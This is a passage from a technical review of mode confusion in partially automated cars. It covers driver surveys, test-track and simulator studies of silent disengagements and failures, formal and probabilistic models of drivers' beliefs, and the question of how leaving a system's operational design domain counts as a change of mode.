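
The answers about hands differed more between the levels. For partial automation, over 99% said they would have their hands on the wheel after every intervention. For conditional automation, the figure was 60% after pressing the accelerator, 66% after braking, 77% after turning the wheel and 95% after a takeover request. Respondents generally expected the more advanced system to keep doing more of the driving. If a Level 3 car handed back all control when its driver braked, about a third of these respondents might have no hands on the wheel.

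The respondents were answering about an imagined car, and half had little or no experience with a real one, so the table doesn't show how often people misunderstand their own cars. What people say they would do also differs from what they do. In Gothenburg, five of 16 drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2, though the researchers observed ordinary use rather than the moments after an intervention.

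### Owners and their own cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, put a similar question to 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars with partial automation. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) asked them about cooperative steering, in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Of the four makes, only Ford and Nissan had systems that worked this way at the time.

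Most owners in all four groups thought their system was cooperative. Ford and Nissan owners who thought so were right. In a Tesla or General Motors car, however, steering switches off the lane centring, so an owner who believes the system is cooperative may steer around a pothole, relax their grip and wait for the car to centre itself when it will not. Many owners of systems that require hands on the wheel also thought they could use them hands-free for extended periods.

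This does not necessarily contradict the Delft survey, in which 94% said that the driver would be steering after turning the wheel. Someone who turns the wheel is mainly steering at that moment, whether or not the assistance is still on. The IIHS question is more useful for studying mode confusion because it is closer to asking which mode the car is in, while the Delft question is about who is steering.

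Mueller and colleagues say the result supports cooperative steering, since that design matches what most drivers already believe. Owners of cooperative systems were also more willing to steer towards one side of the lane in the situations they saw on video, so the design may help keep drivers involved.

Some owners do not know which assistance functions their car has. In a later Delft study, *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from 2021 or later. They included only models that, according to a *Consumer Reports* catalogue, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance in every version. Anyone who said their car lacked either function was therefore almost certainly wrong. 17.1% said their car did not have adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it did not have lane-keeping assistance.

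Owners were wrong about lane keeping more often than about cruise control, but they were slightly more confident in their answers about lane keeping (77.5% were very or fully confident, compared with 73.4% for cruise control). This is consistent with a separate study by Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in which drivers were most often unsure about whether they used adaptive cruise control. Asking drivers what they are unsure about would therefore direct a designer to cruise control rather than lane keeping.

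Owners who were right and confident usually explained that they had tried the function, while those who were wrong and doubtful disproportionately said that they had never tried it or had received no information about it. Mohammad and colleagues suggest a short demonstration by the dealer, or a prompt from the car the first time conditions are suitable. They tested neither and did not observe anyone using a function for the first time, so the link between these gaps in knowledge and confusion at the wheel is still an inference.

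An owner who does not know about their car's lane keeping has a user model with a missing mode. This may do no harm if they never switch the function on. Believing that the car has a function it lacks is more dangerous, but the survey could not detect this error because every car in it was supposed to have both functions.

### Knowing the rule and following it

These studies try to measure what is usually called mode awareness, which covers knowing which function is active and what the driver has to do in that mode. *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, by Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020), divides the measurement of mode awareness into two "pillars", knowledge and behaviour. Knowledge is what the driver understands about the system and its limits. Behaviour includes how the driver divides their attention, compared with a target for that mode, and whether they can control the car when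 they need to.

Drivers' knowledge of what they must do and their actual behaviour need separate measures, because either can be good while the other is bad. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding* (2025) measured knowledge alone. Participants saw displays for a Level 2 car and were asked whether the driver had to keep hold of the wheel. With no hands-on indicator, 82.5% answered correctly. An icon of hands on a wheel raised this to 87.8%, and adding the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" raised it to 94.4%. This suggests that a plain sentence on the display teaches the rule to most people who would otherwise miss it, but the study did not measure whether they would then keep holding the wheel on a long drive.

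An IIHS field trial measured only drivers' behaviour. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten volunteers instrumented Volvo S90s with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous lane centring. For four weeks, the instruments recorded which function was on, whether the driver's hands were on the wheel and whether the driver was handling a phone or other electronics.

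The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone, compared with manual driving. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less.

The recordings of drivers' hands and phones don't show what the drivers believed about the mode. Drivers may have slowly lost mode awareness and come to treat Level 2 as if it were Level 3, or they may have known all along that the car was in Level 2 and needed supervision, but grown bored or come to trust it.

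A driver who is wrong about the mode needs a clearer display or a simpler machine. Those changes would do little for a driver who knows the mode and looks at a phone anyway, so Reagan and colleagues call for stronger driver monitoring, particularly systems that track the head or eyes. Asking drivers about the mode during the drive could help tell the two cases apart, but the question may prompt them to check it. Asking after the drive avoids that problem but relies on memory.

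Researchers have not settled on a solution. Plum and Shi (2026) still described their *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* as work in progress in April 2026.

### How often, and with what harm?

None of these studies yields a rate of confusion per mile. In the Gothenburg drives, the rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per driver or per takeover request. The route was planned to include four requests in each direction, so the 16 drivers would have received about 128. Three drivers, or 19%, expressed confusion, each at the first request. Those three requests were about 2% of the total. A regulator could not use either percentage to estimate how often an owner gets confused in their second year with the car.

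Experience probably changes the rate, but does not always lower it. Wilson's participants made their accidental switch-offs early in the trials. Kim and colleagues expect practice to reduce such errors, but warn that a driver who never learns the cause may keep repeating them. The IIHS volunteers became less engaged over time. If long use makes drivers better at knowing the mode but worse at watching the road, a single figure per mile would combine two opposite trends.

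The count of cases is also incomplete, because observers record confusion only when the driver says something or acts oddly. A driver who wrongly believes that lane centring is on, but is holding the wheel on a straight road, shows no sign of confusion. If the car switches off a function without a signal, even the driver may never find out.

The evidence on harm is weaker still. The 16 Gothenburg drives add up to about 12 hours on the road, far too little time to expect a crash at any realistic crash rate, and the larger surveys involved no driving. To link confusion to harm, a study would need to record the mode, the driver's belief about it and the outcome for the same people over a very large driving distance. Instruments can record the mode and the outcome, but the driver's belief is hard to measure for the same reasons it is hard to measure during a 45-minute drive.

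## What happens when assistance stops or fails without a signal?

A driver can lose a car's help without warning in two ways. In a silent disengagement, an assistance function switches off without a signal the driver notices, so the driver wrongly believes it is still on. This happened to the drivers in Gothenburg who touched a pedal and discovered only later that Level 2 was off. In a silent failure, the function stays on but mishandles the situation without warning. The driver may know the correct mode even as the car heads for something it should avoid.

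Researchers use these terms differently. Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, define silent failure much as above but also include sudden shutdowns. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reserve the term for a system that isn't working as intended. They use "system limitation" for a declared weakness, which drivers can often read about in the manual beforehand. On the road, a silent failure and a system limitation look the same to the driver, because in both cases the car carries on without warning.

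### The two cases in divergence analysis

The formal method handles silent disengagement well. Suppose a cruise control goes from Following to Standby through an internal event. The program then reaches the pair (Standby, Following), in which the machine is in Standby but the driver's model is still in Following. It detects the mismatch through the resume button, which starts the system from Standby and does nothing in Following. With lane centring, using the steering wheel doesn't distinguish the modes, so the program finds the mismatch only if the analyst has labelled them. As with the silent gear shift, the fix is to change the machine or its display.

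The formal studies assume that sensing works, but this example applies their conditions to a case where it fails. A car is following a lorry under adaptive cruise control when a motorcycle merges into the gap. The sensors do not detect the motorcycle, and the car still keeps its distance from the lorry. If the target is defined as the vehicle directly ahead, the car has gone from "following, target tracked" to "following, target missed". The driver can see the motorcycle merge but cannot tell whether the car has detected it, because the display correctly shows "following" in both states.

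| Check | Following to Standby, no signal | Target tracked to target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible driver actions (Eom and Lee) | Fails | Passes |
| Full control (Combéfis) | Fails | Passes |
| Direct mode changes only (Byrnes and Sturton) | Fails | Passes, unless the missed target is a separate mode |

The compatibility conditions are met even when the car fails to detect the motorcycle, because braking still cancels the system and accelerating still overrides it.

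Full control also compares observations, but it allows an expected event never to occur. When the motorcycle slows down, the driver expects the car to brake, and the car's failure to brake causes the harm. Requiring the two sets of observations to match wouldn't help, because in both states the car can still brake when the lorry does. The analyst would have to link the braking to its cause and add a deadline, which these untimed models lack. For example, the car could be required to brake within a second of the vehicle directly ahead braking.

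The rule against mode changes without driver input does not flag the change if both states belong to the Following mode. It does if "target missed" is a separate mode, but an analyst who thought to define that mode already knows about the failure, so the program can add only a list of the situations that lead to it.

No user model could keep track of such a mode, but a driver could instead use a model in which the car, in Following, may or may not brake for whatever is ahead. A driver who believed this would never be surprised, and manufacturers more or less ask Level 2 drivers to believe it in their manuals. People may find it hard to keep believing this when the car brakes correctly every time.

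### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this at Volvo with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. In two of the experiments, which Pipkorn and colleagues describe in detail, 76 drivers supervised a car that appeared to steer and control its own speed for 30 minutes behind a robot-controlled lead car. A safety driver in the back seat was actually driving. The researchers told participants that they had to supervise throughout and intervene when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. Sixty of the 76 had classroom training.

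The lead car then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor warned the driver.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, for the 30 who had to hold the wheel, their hands on it. The crash rate was similar for drivers who had to hold the wheel and those who did not.

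Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They knew the assistance was on but misjudged what it would do, which is mode confusion in its second sense. Among the drivers who avoided the object, 74% had also expected the car to act or had been unsure whether it would. Most of them realised in time that they had to intervene, while 77% of those who crashed realised it too late or not at all.

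Similarly, only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation crashed. But drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had crashed had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the car. Inattention probably contributed too. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise a separate analysis of the preceding half hour, in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead.

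The experiment gave drivers half an hour of faultless assistance on a closed track and then a single emergency with about three seconds to respond, so I wouldn't use the 28% as an estimate for public roads. But it does show that teaching the right user model may not be enough. These drivers had heard that the car might not react to an object in the lane, and many still waited for it to react.

### Faults the driver can feel

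Drivers did much better in a BMW study on highways in Phoenix. Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, had 20 people drive hands-free while a safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the shoulder. The first drift came with an urgent takeover request and the second with no warning. All 18 drivers with usable video steered back after both drifts, reacting within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. They reacted faster with a warning. Practice cannot explain this, because they had more experience by the time of the unwarned drift.

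Some of these drivers had a badly wrong user model but still grabbed the wheel quickly. In interviews after the drive, eight of the 18 said the system was responsible for the driving, and four thought it would always warn them early.

The conditions were favourable because the safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and the space beside the car was clear. Several cars put a wheel over the lane marking, which did no harm because the shoulder was empty. The safety driver sometimes had to steady the car after a driver overreacted.

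Drivers have less room to recover when assistance fails in a bend. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study with 32 drivers in which the automated steering reached its limit in a corner. Every driver left the lane and entered the oncoming one. Their steering reaction times rose to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. These times are not much slower than the slowest in Phoenix, so the difference between the two studies may be due more to the road than to the drivers.

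The same study included phantom braking, in which the emergency braking system brakes when there is no hazard. Drivers could hardly have missed this fault, but 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, even though half of the participants had received the kind of information found in real manuals.

Compared with the Volvo experiments, the Phoenix drifts suggest that drivers respond better when the car acts wrongly than when it fails to act. Drivers can see and feel a drift, while a car that fails to brake keeps doing what it has done for the past half hour. If drivers do respond this way, full control is lenient about the mismatch they find hardest to notice. The two studies also differ in the time available and the kind of obstacle, so this comparison can't settle the question.

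### Showing what the car has detected

A display could make a silent failure visible. In a simulator, Wang and colleagues gave 48 drivers one of four head-up displays, which project images onto the driver's view of the road. One drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew the car's planned path, a third showed both, and the fourth showed neither. Each driver faced six failures with no alarm, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a construction zone. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, or the planned path ran straight through the hazard.

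Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's tally and did nothing in the other 32. (Six events per driver would make 288.) Drivers who saw the boxes reported better situation awareness than those with no display, and drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over. The evidence for the boxes is therefore an indirect statistical effect through the awareness ratings, which drivers gave after they knew how the event had turned out.

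The planned path raised drivers' trust in the car. That is an awkward result for a display meant to help them catch its mistakes.

A takeover here meant turning the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake by more than a tenth of its travel. The simulator then paused, with an average of about 1.1 seconds of lead time left, so the experiment did not test whether the car would have missed the pedestrian. The drivers had also practised on a silent failure and could expect more failures. For both reasons, their success rate is not comparable with that of the Volvo drivers, who met one obstacle after half an hour without any obstacles.

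In the formal method's terms, the boxes make an internal event observable. But a driver notices a missing box only by looking at the pedestrian who should have one, and by then has already seen the hazard. The driver does learn from the missing box that the car probably won't respond to the pedestrian.

### Three cars of one model

When a car does give alerts, a driver might hope to learn when to expect them. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) reports tests of three 2018 cars on a closed track and a public highway. On the track, the researchers set up a mock construction site, where a painted line shifted the lane sideways and traffic cones blocked the original lane. Each car drove through it ten times on Autopilot, Tesla's combination of steering and cruise control.

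| Car | Trials in which it avoided the cones | Trials with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

The test driver had to intervene in all ten of Car 2's trials, and the car gave the fewest alerts. In seven of the trials, it headed for the cones without warning and the driver had to steer away.

In another test, the lane markings ended just before two sharp curves. According to Tesla's documentation, the car should alert the driver within 0.4 seconds of the markings disappearing, but none of the cars did. The first alerts came in three separate stretches of track, centred about 37, 194 and 380 metres after the start of the first curve. In ten of the 30 trials, the car drove through the curves without markings for roughly 25 seconds and reached the last stretch before alerting the driver. It stayed on the track each time, and all 30 trials ended in a safe stop.

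Once an alert began, the second stage followed after 10 seconds and the third after another 5, as Tesla specifies, except in one trial in which car 2 skipped a stage. An analyst could reliably include those timers in a machine model. But the start of the sequence depends on when the vision system can no longer track the lane, which varied between cars and sometimes between trials in the same car.

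A third test used cruise control without automated steering. The driver nudged the car towards the edge of the road, where lane departure assistance should have steered it back. In half of the valid trials, the car neither gave an alarm nor helped steer.

In the highway test, when Autopilot prompted the driver to put a hand on the wheel, the driver turned the wheel slightly until the message disappeared. Autopilot stayed on in 137 of 149 cycles, but in five it switched off and returned control to the driver. The other seven, all in car 2, ended in unsafe driving such as hitting the rumble strip. As far as the driver could tell, the same action in the same mode led to two different modes. A steering-force threshold that the driver cannot see might explain the difference. Two chimes marked the switch-off and two beeps accompanied the prompt, so a driver who was only half listening might confuse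 them.

Three cars are a small sample, and they ran different software versions. Car 2 also had a different computer and all-wheel drive. The tests are from 2020, so they don't describe Teslas on sale today. But they cast doubt on using a single machine model for the Tesla Model 3, since an overnight update may change when the car gives an alert.

### Which of the two can a car announce?

Some evidence suggests that a timely alert would have prevented the Volvo crashes. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that nobody crashed in the same event when the car issued a takeover request beforehand. However, the drivers' role was also different, because the function in that experiment took full responsibility for the driving until the request. They were therefore driving manually when they met the obstacle and had no reason to expect the car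 to avoid it.

The researchers had also placed the obstacle themselves, and a human operator simulated the automation, so the request did not depend on sensors detecting the obstacle. A real car would not issue a request if it failed to detect a garbage bag.

A disengagement is easier to announce, because the car's software usually carries out the change and can sound a chime at the same time. If no signal comes, the designer probably left it out and can easily add one. A loss of power might also silence the chime, which is a reason to give the warning a separate power supply. Making the signal noticeable and specific is harder. Some hands-free systems return the steering to the driver while the cruise control stays on, and a driver who hears only that "assistance" has ended may not know who is controlling the speed.

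Alerts also draw the driver's eyes to the display. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving. This does little harm if the request comes early, but could be dangerous if the hazard is already close.

To announce a silent failure, the car needs a second source of information, such as another sensor that detects the motorcycle the first one missed. With that information, it could often brake as well as warn. The car can sometimes detect lost lane markings without a second source, because software can test how well it is tracking a lane and alert the driver when the tracking gets poor. If the software reacted to weaker evidence, it would warn earlier but raise more false alarms.

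Better sensing makes silent failures rarer, but a system can't alert drivers to failures it doesn't detect. Drivers may also be less prepared for these failures, since people tend to pay less attention as automation improves. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay actively involved.

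## Can divergence be expressed as a probability?

A search for diverging states shows only whether divergence is possible, so it gives the same result for a car whose lane centring drops out silently about once a month and for one where this happens about once an hour.

The problem gets worse if the analyst allows for drivers who miss signals. Almost any change of mode can then leave the driver with the wrong belief, so the program flags nearly every change.

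### Modes and beliefs

Janssen, Boyle and colleagues (2019), in *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, attach probabilities to the car's modes and the driver's beliefs. A Markov model has a set of states, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the present one. In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the state but can see a sign, which each state produces with some probability. Janssen and colleagues treat the car's mode as the hidden state and the driver's belief about the mode as the sign.

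The model needs two sets of numbers. If the car is in mode $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the probability that it will be in mode $j$ at the next step, and $b_{ik}$ is the probability that the driver believes it is in mode $k$. Each set must cover every possibility, so

$$\sum_j a_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k b_{ik} = 1.$$

Mode confusion is any case where $k$ differs from $i$. Janssen and colleagues divide these cases into misses and false alarms, terms from signal detection theory. In a miss, the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, and so fails to act. In a false alarm, the driver believes they have to act although the automation is on.

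Janssen and colleagues' first example is a car with three modes: manual driving, conventional cruise control and adaptive cruise control. If the analyst adds an "other" category for anything unforeseen, the model can have up to $2 \times (3+1)^2 = 32$ links. They draw only 16, nine between modes and seven from modes to beliefs. They leave out the "other" category and the beliefs they consider unlikely, including the belief that adaptive cruise control is on when the car is in manual.

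That last omission is hard to defend, because it removes a miss. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a finding that up to a third of drivers had at some stage forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was engaged. The Gothenburg drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident made much the same mistake. However, Janssen and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration. For a real system, they advise assuming at first that every wrong belief is possible and recording the reason for removing each one. A reviewer can then find and challenge doubtful omissions.

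The second example is a Tesla Model S. Pulling a lever once starts adaptive cruise control, and pulling it twice quickly adds automatic steering. If the car registers only one of the two pulls, the driver may sit back while nobody steers. Turning the wheel switches off automatic steering but leaves cruise control on, so a driver who wanted full manual control may not realise that the car still controls the speed. In both cases the car is in cruise control without automatic steering, but the drivers have different wrong beliefs about it. Janssen and colleagues therefore split that mode into three states, one for drivers who understand it and one for each mistake.

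Each of these states pairs a mode with a belief, which solves a problem in the first example. There, the belief depends only on the current mode, so the model draws a new belief at every step. A driver could realise that the cruise control is off and a minute later believe, for no reason, that it is on again. The belief also has no effect on the mode, even though a driver who realises that assistance has stopped will often switch it back on. With paired states, a belief lasts until something changes it. In the third example, the driver notices on a curved road that the car is not keeping to its lane, and again pulls the lever twice.

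### An example with invented numbers

Janssen and colleagues give no values for their probabilities and acknowledge that nobody had estimated them exactly. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real car.

The example has three paired states: assistance is on and the driver knows it, assistance is off but the driver believes it is on, and assistance is off and the driver knows it. Each minute, working assistance drops out silently with probability 0.01, a confused driver notices the dropout with probability 0.3, and a driver who has noticed switches assistance back on with probability 0.5. For simplicity, the example has no false alarms.

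Over a long period, drivers must enter each state as often as they leave it. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of time in the three states, then

$$0.01\,p_1 = 0.3\,p_2 = 0.5\,p_3, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1.$$

In the solution, the driver spends 94.9% of the time with working assistance, 3.2% confused and 1.9% aware that assistance is off. Confusion ends with probability 0.3 a minute, so an episode lasts 1/0.3, or about 3.3, minutes on average.

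The table shows what happens when one probability changes and the other two stay the same.

| Change | Share of time confused | Average episode | Average time between drop-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 3.3 min | 105 min |
| Drop-out 0.02 | 6.0% | 3.3 min | 55 min |
| Drop-out 0.005 | 1.6% | 3.3 min | 205 min |
| Noticing 0.6 | 1.6% | 1.7 min | 104 min |
| Noticing 0.15 | 6.1% | 6.7 min | 109 min |
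| Re-engaging 1.0 | 3.2% | 3.3 min | 104 min |
| Re-engaging 0.25 | 3.1% | 3.3 min | 107 min |

The chance of re-engaging hardly affects how much of the time the driver is confused, because the confusion has ended by then. When drop-outs are rare, the share of time confused is roughly the drop-out probability divided by the noticing probability, so halving the drop-out probability reduces confusion about as much as doubling the noticing probability.

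The two repairs still have different effects on the road. Halving the drop-outs halves the number of episodes, which helps most if assistance tends to fail in bends, where the danger is immediate. Doubling the chance of noticing shortens the episodes, cutting the share of confused drivers who are still confused after five minutes from 17% to 1%. This helps on a long straight road, where the driver has some time before the next bend.

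The example also assumes that the chance of noticing is the same in every minute. Real drivers might notice within seconds because the car drifts, or fail to notice until the road curves. A semi-Markov model can represent a chance that changes over time, because its probabilities also depend on the time already spent in a state. *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025) uses a semi-Markov model to study traffic flow because the cars it models cannot switch modes during fixed "lockout" periods.

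In this example, a semi-Markov model would give the same 3.2% as long as the average episode still lasted 3.3 minutes. But that average could include a few very long episodes. If nine out of ten episodes lasted half a minute and the tenth lasted 29 minutes, the average would be almost unchanged, and the long episodes would account for 87% of the confused time.

### Where the numbers could come from

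A manufacturer could count drop-outs from the car's own records. The chance of noticing a drop-out depends on the driver, and existing formal models of people offer little help in estimating it. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, review models of people who operate aviation systems. Of the 12 entries in their comparison of formal models, only one handles probabilities, and it concerns errors in carrying out tasks. The entry for mode confusion includes neither probabilities nor timing. Simulation models include probabilities more often. For example, researchers have used hidden Markov models to predict the next actions of people supervising unmanned vehicles.

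Two studies of driving start from ACT-R, a framework for simulating human perception, memory and action with explicit rules. Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, turned an existing ACT-R driver into a Markov model. Its steering and acceleration follow fixed equations, but its decision to change lanes is probabilistic and allows for errors in judging distance. For example, the probability of pulling out to overtake falls exponentially as the time gap to the car ahead grows.

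Eiras and his co-authors tested the model on a simulated 500-metre stretch of two-lane highway. In one scenario, the driver was travelling at 25 m/s, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. A probabilistic model checker calculated a crash probability of 0.489 for the driver alone. The probability was 0.242 with an assistance system that could suggest actions and adjust the steering and acceleration.

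The driver in this scenario has five seconds to brake or change lanes, and real drivers surely do not crash in nearly half of such situations. The fall from 0.489 to 0.242 may still mean the assistance helps, but neither figure is a credible estimate of risk. Eiras and colleagues left validation against real data to future work.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) used an algorithm to learn a finite-state model of a driver. (HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and automation share control.) The algorithm learned from a simulated ACT-R driver rather than from people. The simulated driver followed a car that changed speed on a single-lane road.

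The algorithm gave the simulated driver sequences of time gaps, sorted into four levels, and recorded the acceleration the driver chose and the mental rules it used. It treated two sequences as the same state if the driver responded identically after both to every continuation the algorithm tried. It then compared the model with the driver on random sequences and revised the model after any mismatch. The final model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and gap level. The same kind of algorithm can also learn a model of a machine.

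Hajnorouzi and her co-authors used the learned model to derive a controller that does nothing, gives the driver a hint or brakes, depending on the risk. But the model is deterministic, meaning the same sequence of gaps always produces the same response, so it gives no probabilities. They suggest learning probabilistic models in future and say the approach still needs tests with people.

Neither of these driver models includes what the driver believes about the car's mode, so an analyst would have to add that separately. The models could help estimate how quickly a driver reacts to a shrinking gap, which may be how the driver discovers that cruise control is off.

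Researchers can also count changes in people directly. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sorts participants' responses to a series of driving scenes into three states: Normal, Alert and Takeover. In the highway scenario, 25 of the 57 people in Alert in the first scene moved to Takeover in the second, a transition probability of 43.9%. With so few people, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 31% to 57%. These states are not beliefs about the mode, but researchers could count beliefs the same way by asking participants about the mode in each scene.

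### Beliefs without a record

The main objection to this approach is that nobody observes the driver's belief. In the example, the car's log would show that assistance stays off for an average of 5.3 minutes after a drop-out, but not how much of that time the driver is confused and how much they are aware but not yet ready to switch it back on.

If we swapped the two probabilities, so that drivers notice with probability 0.5 a minute and re-engage with probability 0.3, they would be confused 1.9% of the time instead of 3.2%. The log would show exactly the same pattern of drop-outs and durations, so we could not tell which assignment is right by collecting more logs.

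Janssen and colleagues suggest inferring beliefs from actions. For example, a driver who does not respond when the car sways in its lane may believe that the car is steering. But a distracted driver might not respond either. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that the visible signs of mode confusion overlap with those of distraction and high workload, so researchers often need to combine several kinds of measurement.

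The numbers may also not apply to other cars. Wang and Pinto warn that stochastic models of people generalise poorly to new tasks and contexts. A driver will probably notice sooner if the steering wheel goes slack than if an icon changes colour. Experiments on silent failures measured how often drivers noticed them in emergencies lasting a few seconds, so the rates may not apply to a system that drops out quietly on a straight road.

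An analyst can sometimes reach a conclusion without knowing the exact numbers. Shaikh and Krishnan had no data on how several influences on fatigue combine, so they had a model checker try a range of simple formulas. If the car is safe under all of them, it does not matter which is correct. The guarantee covers only those formulas, and Shaikh and Krishnan did not validate their model of the driver.

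If the drop-out probability in the example lies between 0.005 and 0.02 and the noticing probability between 0.1 and 0.5, with re-engagement still at 0.5, the driver is confused between 1% and 16% of the time. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. But for any probabilities in those ranges, doubling the chance of noticing cuts the confused time by 46% to 50%. A designer choosing between two warnings could rely on that comparison without knowing either probability exactly, but would still need to test whether the better warning doubles the chance of noticing.

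Even the exact share of time spent in divergence would not be enough to calculate the risk of a crash. Van der Ploeg and his co-authors note that this risk also depends on the car's surroundings, such as whether there is a vehicle in the next lane when the car drifts.

A designer can also set a limit on confusion and calculate how quickly drivers need to notice a drop-out. With the original drop-out and re-engagement probabilities, they need to notice within about a minute on average to keep confusion below 1% of the time. Researchers could test whether drivers do so by pausing a simulator at different times after a drop-out and asking them which mode the car is in, much as Eom and Lee did.

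## Is leaving the operational design domain a change of mode?

A driver-assistance system may stay on while the rain gets heavier and the lane markings fade. At some point the car leaves the system's operational design domain (ODD), and the driver may have to start steering, much as after a switch to manual driving. An analyst modeling this has to decide whether leaving the ODD counts as a change of mode.

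The answer depends partly on how the ODD is defined, and *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) describes the concept as loosely defined. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) use the term for the conditions in which relying on a system's learned components is safe. These can differ from the conditions engineers designed for, because engineers may be wrong about where their system is safe.

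### Four sets of conditions

It helps to separate four sets of conditions:

- $E$ (engageable): the car lets the driver switch the system on or keep it on.
- $D$ (declared): the manufacturer says that drivers should use the system.
- $A$ (adequate): the system performs well enough for its role.
- $T$ (trusted): the driver believes that it performs well enough.

The hazard lies where the system is on and the driver trusts it, but it does not perform adequately:

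$$(E \cap T) \setminus A$$

The declared set does not appear in this formula. A manufacturer's statement about where to use a system protects people only if it affects what the software permits, how well the system works or what drivers believe.

The table shows an invented drive with lane centring. According to the manual, drivers should not use the system in heavy rain or where lane markings are worn.

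| Conditions | Engageable | Declared | Adequate | Trusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear markings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works as expected |
| Heavy rain, clear markings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Outside the ODD, but no harm done |
| Heavy rain, worn markings | Yes | No | No | Yes | Hazard |
| Light rain, low sun on a wet road | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Hazard inside the ODD |
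| No visible markings, car signals and stops assisting | No | No | No | No, if the driver notices | Driver steers |
| Dry road, clear markings again | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Driver leaves a working system off |

Leaving the declared set of conditions is neither necessary nor sufficient for the hazard. The manual excludes heavy rain, but the system still works in it when the markings are clear. A driver who makes many such trips may conclude that the manual is too cautious and keep trusting the system in heavy rain when the markings are worn. With low sun on a wet road, a driver can follow the manual and still be in danger, because the glare hides the markings and nobody tested that combination.

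The manufacturer can reduce the hazard by further restricting the conditions in which the software can run, or by improving the sensors. Training drivers to expect less is another option, though the Volvo experiments suggest it may not be enough.

### A boundary the car may not notice

There is a good case for calling departure from the operational design domain a mode change. Modes differ in how the machine behaves towards its user, and lane centring behaves differently once it can barely detect the lane. It may follow the next bend or drift out of the lane. Eom and Lee treated armed and cancelled cruise control as separate modes, and drivers need to know about this change in lane centring more than they need to know which of those two modes their cruise control is in.

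At Level 2, however, the machine may have no state that records the crossing. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the rules for these cars, defines "active" mode as the condition in which the system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. System boundaries are roughly the manufacturer's declared limits, plus any conditions that affect whether the system can work as intended. If the system considers itself outside them, it is "inactive", a form of stand-by.

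The mode therefore depends on the car's assessment of the road rather than on the road itself. A car that has not detected that the markings are worn stays in active mode. The driver's legal duty doesn't change at the domain's boundary either, since a Level 2 driver has to supervise on both sides.

A formal model can treat leaving the ODD as three separate events. First, the road conditions cross the ODD's boundary. Then the car detects the crossing, which is an internal event. Finally, the car signals the crossing to the driver, which is an observation. If all three happen almost at once, the crossing works like any other announced mode change. In the Tesla track tests, however, the alert came well after the lane markings had ended.

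Sometimes there is no clear boundary crossing to detect. Suppose that as the lane markings fade, the chance that the car loses the lane in the next kilometre rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and then to one in ten. The analyst has to choose where adequate performance ends. One possible threshold comes from Regulation 171, under which a system counts as having a declared capability, such as stopping for a stationary vehicle up to a certain speed, if it succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. That success rate may be reasonable if the driver is watching the road, but would be alarming otherwise.

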